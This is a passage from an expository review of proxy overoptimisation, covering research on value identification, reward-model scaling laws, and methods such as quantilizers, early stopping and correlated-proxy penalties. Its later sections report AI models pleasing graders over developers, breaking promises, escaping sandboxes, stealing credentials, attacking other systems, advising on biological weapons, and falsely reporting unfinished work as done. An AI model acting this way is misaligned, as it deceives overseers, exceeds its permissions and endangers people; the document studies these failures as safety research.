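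Cross and colleagues conclude that a stronger assumption is needed about the machine that a training process in effect uses. For a neural network, that means knowing which ideas are simple in terms of what the network has already learned. A network trained on human writing probably has compact ways to represent kindness and fairness, but probably also approval and flattery.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

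Language models have changed this debate because they can judge many moral questions about as well as people do. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should therefore have become more optimistic. They had often said that value identification was hard, and Barnett understands value identification as producing an explicit function that judges outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Barnett was writing, generally did what people meant.

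Barnett claimed that developers would soon be able to ask a model how good an outcome was, get an answer about as reliable as a person's, and use those answers as a value function. This goes further than saying that GPT-4 understood human values, since a system that understands them may lie or keep quiet, but he was careful not to claim that GPT-4 cared about them. If models can provide such a value function, he thought, the complexity of human values shows only that an AI has to learn them, because nobody can write them out by hand.

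Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, had always been getting something into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. Complexity mattered, in his view, because complicated values are harder to instill when the method for shaping preferences is unreliable. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said the institute never thought an AI would fail to understand human values.

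One commenter tried to identify the substantive disagreement. They argued that if values are complicated, an AI is unlikely to end up with them by chance, but the very short instruction "ask the language model what is good" can now point to them. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary of his side. A sceptic objected that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair, because a stranger would be slower and lack the context, whereas a language model could be part of the system and follow the system's reasoning from the inside.

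That seems right, but Barnett's function is still a proxy. The evidence for it comes from ordinary questions, whereas an optimiser would search for whatever description of an outcome got the most favourable answer. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human-level moral judgement, and notes that Yudkowsky himself has asked only for an AI that very probably doesn't kill everyone. This is a fair reply about the standard for avoiding extinction, but value fragility concerns very intense optimisation, and nobody has shown that ordinary human judgement would remain reliable under that.

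It is also unclear how anyone could tell that a language model only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. One commenter argued that developers' ability to change how models behave, for example by making them flatter users less, is real evidence of some control over the models' motivations. Another, Vojta Kovarik, granted that current models do care about people's preferences, but said the aim had always been for powerful systems to care robustly, meaning that they have no competing goals, generalise correctly, and don't break down under far more optimisation. He would be more optimistic if developers could make language models that users can't trick into misbehaving, without extra filters on inputs and outputs.

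Kovarik's version is the most useful for judging a particular system because developers can test at least some of it. But a model that passes conversational tests by judging written scenarios well may still do worse once it acts through robots or runs a company. It could then bring about many more outcomes, including some that nobody has described in writing.

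## Measuring overoptimisation in trained systems

Researchers measure overoptimisation by training a system on a proxy, scoring its behaviour by a better standard not used in training, and plotting both scores against optimisation pressure. The result depends on which standard they choose and how they measure pressure. The standard must be practical to consult thousands of times, so it is usually a formula in a simulation or a larger reward model rather than people's considered judgement. Pressure has no single unit, and researchers have used model size, training length, the number of candidate answers and KL divergence. The same proxy can look safe by one of these measures and harmful by another.

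To support value fragility, an experiment would need to start with a proxy close to the true objective and end with an outcome far worse than the best attainable one. Most experiments report loss relative to the starting point or to the highest true score reached during optimisation, and several start with a flaw that the researchers introduced deliberately.

### Nine flawed proxies

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early systematic test, covers nine proxies in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues trained agents on each proxy, varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, and scored the agents' behaviour by the true reward. For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as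 the networks grew. In four of those five, the fall was sudden and came with a change in behaviour that was hard to predict from the smaller networks.

They sorted the proxies into three classes.

| Class | What is wrong with the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It contains the right concerns but gives them the wrong importance | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | It uses a different quantity to capture the same concept | 4 | 3 |
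| Scope | It measures the right thing over too small an area or time | 1 | 1 |

The counts fit the earlier result that roughly right weights preserve most of the value when value is a weighted sum. But the counts are small, and they depend on how optimisation pressure is measured. For example, with a misweighted proxy in Riverraid that undervalued smooth flying, larger networks did not reduce true reward, but training an agent for longer first raised it and then lowered it.

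The clearest ontological failure is in the traffic simulation, where cars from a slip road have to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward depends on average commuting time, but the proxy uses average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge the cars they controlled with only a slight delay to other traffic, while larger ones kept those cars stopped on the slip road.

An example with invented figures shows why this scores well. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges at 15 metres per second and slows the others from 20 to 19, the average speed is about 18.8. If it waits and the others stay at 20, the average is about 19.0. The waiting car lowers the average by only about 1 metre per second however long it waits, but its commuting time keeps growing. Average speed and commuting time therefore disagree without limit if a car never arrives, even though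 they agree about ordinary driving.

Even so, the losses that Pan and colleagues describe in detail are partial. Traffic on the highway kept moving. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The loss was in political cost, which the proxy ignored. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, a result many patients would consider an improvement. The true reward was the cost of treatment to a poorer patient. At the prices used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

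One ontological proxy did no harm. It rewarded the plane in Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the game awards points for destroying enemies. Larger networks flew the plane better, survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints, so true reward rose with the proxy. However, some agents found a bug that let the plane sit still at the start of the level.

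Most of the gaps between proxy and true reward were fairly small when measured by correlation. Pan and colleagues compared the two over 30 runs of each agent and usually found a strong positive correlation, even for agents whose true reward had fallen. The exception was the speed proxy, which correlated negatively with true reward. The most highly correlated pairs showed no harm and the negatively correlated pairs showed the most, so correlation is informative, but a positive correlation did not guarantee that optimising the proxy was harmless.

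The sudden falls are more worrying for anyone who plans to extrapolate from smaller systems. Pan and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent whose behaviour people had found acceptable. They report results for three such detectors on five tasks. Each detector ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time on at least one task, where random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

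### The shape of the curve

Results from language models were smoother. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to plot true quality over a wide range of optimisation pressure, which would have required far too many human ratings. They therefore replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels to serve as proxies.

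A language model then optimised each proxy in one of two ways. In *best-of-n*, it generates n answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

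The constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α gives the rate of improvement and β the rate at which overoptimisation reduces that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted well.

Each formula has a peak. If we measure KL divergence relative to that peak, the shape of the curve beyond it does not depend on α or β. The following shares come from the formulas.

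| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

Zero here means that the system's answers are as good as they were before optimisation, not that they are worthless. Quality falls slowly just past the peak, so a developer who overshoots by a factor of two in KL divergence keeps most of the gain. Overshooting by much is also hard with best-of-n, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If quality peaked when choosing the best of 150 answers, a developer would have to choose from roughly 25 million to lose the whole gain.

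The formulas describe the range that Gao and colleagues tested, which for best-of-n ended at a KL divergence of about 10. Taken literally, both formulas predict an unlimited loss as pressure grows, and Gao and colleagues describe the loss as unlimited. But best-of-n chooses only among answers that the starting model might give, and there are finitely many answers of any fixed length, so the score can't fall below that of the worst such answer.

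Gao, Schulman and Hilton interpret the two constants in their curves, α and β, using Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. Regressional failure affects α, slowing the rise in true reward without reversing it. They attribute β mostly to extremal failure. They think their models were too weak for adversarial failure, and warn that the curves may break down once models are capable of it.

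Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed, so the score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. For instance, if α is 1, reducing β from 1/2 to 1/3 raises the peak gain by about 80% and allows 7.4 times as much KL divergence before the decline. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. When the language model being optimised was larger (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion), it started with a higher score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

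That last result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a more capable system need not exploit a given proxy sooner. It seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks exploited their proxies more, but the two experiments varied different things. Gao and colleagues compared only two model sizes, at equal distances from the starting model, while Pan and colleagues' larger networks could carry out strategies that the smaller ones had never found.

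These proxies were ordinary reward models trained on correct labels, with no deliberately planted flaws. The gold score still began to fall, so learned proxies do contain errors that optimisation exploits. The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because the gold standard was itself a reward model, built in the same way as the proxies and likely to share some of their errors. The curves don't show any difference between the gold model's scores and what people wanted. For example, Gao and colleagues mention raters who choose an answer that only appears to meet their wishes, and the gold model would have learned to score that answer highly too.

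The curve also appears in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge of quality, the formula for reinforcement learning also fit those results, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

### How far more data raises the peak

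Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one for the highest gold score a proxy can reach. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. That score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

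Their explanation treats the task as picking the best of many candidates whose true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
2. The best that anyone could do is to pick the truly best of those 2M answers.
3. The best of 2M draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average.
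4. A limit of K on the KL divergence separately caps the gain at σ√(2K). The smaller of the two caps applies.

If every answer in the data is a possible answer to the new prompt, the cap from the data is about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and about 5.2 with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises the cap by a little over a third. Doubling the cap would take roughly the fourth power of the original number of comparisons, such as a trillion instead of a thousand.

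In the tests with the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so these results don't distinguish between them. Growth in proportion to M or √M fit much worse. The slow growth persisted when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

Part of this slowness has nothing to do with the proxy, so it is weaker evidence than it seems against the hope that more data will make proxies safe. Even someone who could see true values would gain only in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, because outstanding candidates are rare. The experiment measures how high the peak is, but gives little evidence about how far a system falls after passing it. The theory also assumes that each answer's true value is independent of the others, whereas a real reward model generalises from one answer to similar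 ones.

### Varying the size of the gap

None of these experiments varies the proxy's distance from the true objective in a controlled way. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied that distance in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They drew a true reward function and an unrelated one at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to produce proxies ranging from nearly right to entirely unrelated. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward.

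True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. The 19.3% includes even tiny falls and depends on how the proxies were mixed, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. A steady rise in the other experiments doesn't prove success, because true reward under a poor proxy can level off well below the best outcome without ever falling.

Their explanation for the falls in true reward is more useful. As in Skalse and colleagues' work on hackable rewards, the possible policies form a solid region with flat walls, and each reward function is a constant slope across it. An optimiser climbs the proxy's slope in the steepest direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's steepest direction, the climb raises true reward at first. When the optimiser hits a wall, it has to move along the wall to keep raising the proxy,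 which may lower true reward.

A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. The region consists of all points with y between 0 and 4 and x between 0 and 3 − y/2. The true reward is x alone, and the optimiser starts at (0, 0).

| Proxy | Angle from true reward | Where the climb hits the wall | Where it ends | True reward along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.4y | 22° | (2.5, 1) | (3, 0) | 0, 2.5, 3 |
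| x + y | 45° | (2, 2) | (1, 4) | 0, 2, 1 |

With the smaller error, the wall turns the optimiser towards the best outcome, and the optimiser loses nothing. The larger error makes it turn the other way at the wall and lose half of what it had gained. The direction switches at an angle of about 27 degrees, which depends on the slope of the wall.

Karwowski and colleagues found less overoptimisation when the angle was smaller, as this picture suggests. The angle is a version of the standardised distance in *STARC*, which limits the worst possible loss. So in small, fully known environments, a proxy that is close by the right measure tends to be safe, which counts against value fragility in its most general form. But the environments had at most a few hundred states, and nothing in them corresponded to an outcome the developer had never considered.

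At the other extreme, training on a proxy that leaves out the point of the task can lose almost everything. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer legal questions, and rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%.

Accuracy fell mainly because the model stopped giving answers in the required format, which appeared in 90% of responses before training and only 11% afterwards. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and the answer was supposed to come last, but the proxy went on rewarding length beyond that limit. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or had run out of tokens. If it ran out, a longer limit might restore much of the accuracy. Random guessing would have got half of the questions right, so there was also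 little accuracy above chance to lose. The gap between the proxy and the goal was about as large as it could be, so the result is a good warning about careless proxies but not evidence about nearly right ones.

A complete collapse like this seems to be unusual. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that failure in large models "rarely looks like total task collapse". More often, a model learns to look good to whatever evaluates it. The usual cases are mild, such as padding an answer or agreeing with the user, but the survey also covers models that manipulate an automated judge or rewrite the tests they have to pass.

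### Learning to please the grader

Recent experiments on language models mainly test whether the model has learned to do what its developers intend or whatever its grader rewards, rather than measuring the curve. This is the "looks good to the raters" problem again, with an automated grader in place of people.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its developer or its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They used documents because telling a model directly what its grader rewards works badly, since the model may not believe it or may recognise a test. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while the developer prefers the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If the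 model follows the developer, the two copies should differ in one direction, and if it follows the grader, they should differ in the other.

They checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

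| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, while their choices between other parties changed much less. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

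The late version did worse than the early one when the grader was bad but better when the grader was good, breaking its promise 9% of the time compared with the early version's 24%. The loss therefore depends almost entirely on the grader's errors. Højmark and colleagues expect that more varied tasks won't be enough to prevent it, because the single strategy of pleasing the grader scores well on nearly all of them.

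They acknowledge that their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested. The invented documents may also have had side effects. In the early version, both sets of documents made the model more honest than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often.

### What reward hacking can lead to

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing what it should. Højmark and colleagues cite studies from 2025, one of them by Anthropic, in which training that encouraged reward hacking made models misbehave more on unfamiliar prompts. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, before and after it was trained to reward-hack. Its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

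A larger experiment at Anthropic followed in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. They consider the result a plausible picture of what an ordinary training run might produce if a company made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

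The resulting model cheated in training, as expected, but it also behaved far worse elsewhere. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and to satisfy a grader it gave advice on building biological weapons. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in the same simulations, so the training is very likely the cause.

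One of the simulations copied a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to such incidents.

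When there was no clear grader, or no harmful way to score well, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the task. They also found it very hard to detect any problem with ordinary behavioural tests. Anthropic had a similar experience with its own models and security incidents, and wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

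Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what Yudkowsky's argument requires. The model was nearly right by developers' usual tests, and it would do serious harm in a small class of situations. But the gap in the training signal was not small, because Qi and colleagues chose environments for their flaws. The model's goal also limited the harm. A system that pursues a high score on its current task has no obvious use for the rest of the universe once the task is over, though very long tasks, or rewards that depend on distant results, would weaken that limit.

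### Work that looks finished

Everyday use provides weaker evidence, but it involves systems that a company considered ready to sell. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes working mostly with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, the models often skipped the harder parts and then reported that they had finished. For example, when asked to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, Opus 4.5 left out substantial parts without mentioning it. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted immediately that it had not.

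The author thinks the models pursue apparent success through a mix of habits that scored well in training, rather than as a single goal. The likely cause is grading that rewarded work for looking good on tasks where quality is hard to check, which would also explain why the problem was worst on those tasks. On very difficult ones, runs that cheated and exaggerated could accomplish less than other runs but look better to a second AI system that reviewed them.

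The loss in these cases is partial. The models were still useful, though less than they seemed, and the author saw no coherent plan to sabotage anything. The evidence is also one person's account of unusually hard tasks, on which the models often worked alone for long periods. Anthropic has since released newer models. The author gave a 70% chance that these particular problems would shrink greatly within a year, and 45% that they would almost disappear, judged on tasks of similar difficulty for the models of the time.

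The essay's most important observation for judging proxies is that, in the author's experience, AI systems were getting better at producing work that seems good faster than at producing work that is good, especially where checking is hard. If that is right, the gap grows most where it is hardest to measure. The author expected the problem to last longest on tasks where experts disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. Redwood Research counts much of AI safety research among these tasks.

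## Choosing how hard to optimise the proxy

A developer who can't improve a proxy further can still decide how hard to optimise it. There are several proposals for where to stop, and each requires the developer to know something other than the true objective, such as how often a trusted source of actions does harm or how large the proxy's error could be.

### Choosing at random from the top

A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a source of actions that people already consider fairly safe, such as the plans that competent people would propose. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The developer chooses a fraction q, and the quantilizer then does the following:

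1. It ranks the actions by their expected proxy score.
2. It keeps the highest-ranking actions, up to a total probability of q under the base distribution.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Write B(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and P(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The third step divides the probabilities of the kept actions by q so that they add up to 1, and the other actions get zero. So P(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be any harm that the proxy overlooks, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

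expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore does at most 100 times as much expected harm as the base distribution. The developer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful, only how much harm the base distribution does on average. MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm scores higher on the proxy. This is because the limit caps each action's probability at B(a)/q, and the quantilizer already gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

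Suppose one plan in a million under the base distribution leads to a catastrophe, and the proxy gives those plans its highest scores. A maximiser would certainly choose one. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose one at most once in 10,000 times. If the value of the other plans is normally distributed and the proxy ranks them correctly, the quantilizer's choice averages about 2.7 standard deviations above a typical plan. Even with the risk of catastrophe, its choice is then better on average than a typical plan, as long as the catastrophe is less than about 27,000 standard deviations worse than a typical plan.

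The guarantee weakens as catastrophes become more common or q becomes smaller. The table gives the highest possible chance that the quantilizer chooses a catastrophe.

| Chance under the base distribution | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | no limit |
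| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | no limit | no limit |

Once catastrophes are as common as q, they could fill the whole of the top fraction, and the bound excludes nothing.

Repetition also weakens the guarantee. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per decision adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over 10,000 independent decisions, compared with 1% for the base distribution. The problem is worse if the harm comes from a combination of actions. With q = 0.01 for each decision, a particular pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, and a sequence of ten can become 10²⁰ times as likely. Applying the procedure once to whole sequences would limit the increase to a factor of 100 again, but the system would have to plan everything in advance.

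MIRI lists repeated decisions as a weakness of quantilization, along with situations where ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. Suppose 1% of ordinary actions do 100 units of unnoticed harm and another 1% do 100 units of unnoticed good. These effects cancel out on average under the base distribution, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose only from the harmful 1%. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if there is a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action. If the proxy can both underrate and overrate actions without limit, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

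Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from people's demonstrations of three simple games. In one, a simulated hopping robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. Systems that fully optimised the proxy exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. But only the hopping robot with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those, a pinball game, was the only game of the three that had a theoretical guarantee. That guarantee assumes an exact base distribution, whereas these systems learned theirs from a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

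Comparing the quantilizer's ordinary results with random samples from the base distribution also provides the most practical warning sign. A hundred trials can show whether the quantilizer's results are better, even though a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance would probably not appear in them. If the results aren't better, the developer is accepting extra risk without any benefit.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that a developer with a language model can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. With N = 100, this puts the same limit on each answer's probability as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Training a system to act this way without drawing all the samples is harder. A reply under a post in Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem, and *Explained Simply Quantilizers* describes quantilizers as "just theoretical right now".

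Choosing q sensibly requires an estimate of how often the proxy is badly wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a formula for a simple case, in which an agent can stay in any state but the observed reward is false in a share s of them. The agent visits every state, then settles in one picked at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. If true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best guarantee comes from δ = 1 − √s, and the agent loses at most 1 − (1 − √s)² compared with the best state. Raising the share of false states from one in 10,000 to one in 100 lowers the best threshold from 0.99 to 0.9 and raises the maximum loss from 0.02 to 0.19. A less reliable proxy therefore calls for a lower threshold, and the agent can lose more even with the best one.

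### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues explained geometrically why true reward can rise and then fall, and also derived a rule for when to stop optimising the proxy. The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the direction in which the proxy increases fastest and the direction in which the true reward increases fastest.

1. Before each step, work out how much the proxy would rise per unit of distance travelled through the region of possible policies.
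2. Divide this by the proxy's steepest slope.
3. Stop if the result is less than sin θ.

The ratio is 1 while the optimiser moves in the proxy's steepest direction, and it falls when a constraint forces the optimiser to turn away from that direction. Once the ratio is below sin θ, the optimiser is moving at an angle of more than 90° − θ to the steepest direction. At least one reward function within an angle θ of the proxy would then decrease, and it might be the true one.

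The rule is easy to apply to the earlier two-dimensional example, where the true reward is x. The table assumes the developer knows the angle exactly.

| Proxy | θ | sin θ | Ratio along the wall | True reward if the optimiser stops at the wall | True reward if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.4y | 22° | 0.37 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 3 |
| x + y | 45° | 0.71 | 0.32 | 2 | 1 |

The rule stops the optimiser at the wall in both cases, which prevents a loss with the second proxy but gives up a gain with the first. The developer can't tell the two cases apart, because the rule has to protect against every reward function within the angle θ.

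In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but following it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Without the rule, true reward fell in only about a fifth of those experiments. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. The loss tended to be smaller when θ was small, meaning the proxy was better.

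Setting the limit on the angle too high only makes the optimiser stop sooner than necessary, but setting it too low can remove the protection entirely. In the second case above, a developer who believed that the angle was at most 18° would let the optimiser continue to a true reward of 1. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data, or from expert judgements of a sample of behaviour. Expert judgements can also reveal that the limit was too low, if they become less favourable while the rule still allows the optimiser to continue.

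### Staying close to a trusted policy

A penalty for moving away from trusted behaviour works more gradually. The usual KL penalty can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, and *Correlated Proxies* proposes a replacement with a guarantee. The paper defines a proxy as a reward function that has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward across the situations and actions that a trusted policy produces. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. It defines reward hacking as getting less true reward than the trusted policy does.

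Let g be the rise in the proxy and D the chi-squared divergence from the trusted policy. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, the guarantee is

rise in true reward ≥ (g − √((1 − ρ²)D)) / ρ

Suppose D = 4 and the proxy has risen by 1.5. If ρ is 0.9, true reward has risen by at least 0.7. If ρ is 0.5, the formula gives −0.46, so true reward may have fallen. A developer who trusts the value of ρ can use this as a warning sign without seeing the true reward, because once the right-hand side turns negative, the formula no longer guarantees that true reward has risen.

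The divergence has to compare the situations that policies reach as well as the actions they take. In the diabetes simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the trusted one, but the patient's blood sugar gradually moves far outside the healthy range. In these tests the true reward was the patient's health, and the proxy was the cost of treatment. The table gives the median true reward in four settings; higher (less negative) values are better.

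| Setting | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

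Without a penalty, optimising the proxy did serious harm in every setting. With the chi-squared penalty, the systems achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and diabetes settings, but only 11% in the COVID simulation. The COVID proxy omits political cost, and staying close to the trusted policy prevented most of the harm but didn't help the system find a better policy.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because each one uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a developer who can't see the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. They also think a single proxy is too narrow a basis for training, so their method considers every reward function that has a correlation of ρ with the proxy and trains the system to do as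 well as possible under whichever one gives it the lowest reward.

That worst case has an exact formula. In the same units, the smallest possible rise in true reward is

ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(D − g²)

With ρ = 0.9, D = 4 and g = 1.5, this is 0.77, slightly better than the 0.7 from the earlier formula. The gain comes from recognising that part of the move away from the trusted policy raised the proxy, and that this part tends to raise true reward too.

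In the traffic, COVID, diabetes and chatbot settings, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case results than the one in *Correlated Proxies*, and a competitive true reward. The better worst-case results aren't surprising, since they trained the method for the worst case. A more independent test used 1,000 random sets of weights for the features of the true reward in traffic and COVID. Across a wide range of correlations, their method had the highest average reward, and its reward varied the least.

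A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when this assumption held but got worse when the true reward included features absent from training, so omitted features are still a problem even for a system that prepares for every possible weighting of the known ones.

Both methods depend on ρ, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for diabetes. They chose these values for performance, so the values don't show how close the proxies were. The guarantee also covers only situations that the trusted policy sometimes reaches. When trained systems reached other situations, Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the worst-case figures and reported separately how often this happened. In some tests,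 their estimates may have missed these cases.

### Changing the proxy along the way

The methods so far keep one proxy and limit how far a system follows it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider replacing the proxy at regular intervals. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value people gain from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses. At each interval, the designer writes a new proxy from the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else constant. Under their conditions, which include constant or diminishing returns, this converges to the best attainable outcome.

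In the content feed example, value is the sum of the attributes. Raising an attribute by one unit takes more resources the higher it already is, so the lowest attribute is the most sensitive to a change in resources.

| Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
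| Revenue and quality | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each proxy here contains at most two of the four attributes, yet the feed reaches the best outcome in three steps. If the system had optimised the first proxy without holding quality and diversity constant, U would have fallen to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a system that can't hold the other attributes constant can still increase true value if its proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, the changes are small enough, and the system doesn't waste resources. The designer therefore has to update the proxy before the system changes the world too much. If the system might waste resources, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately.

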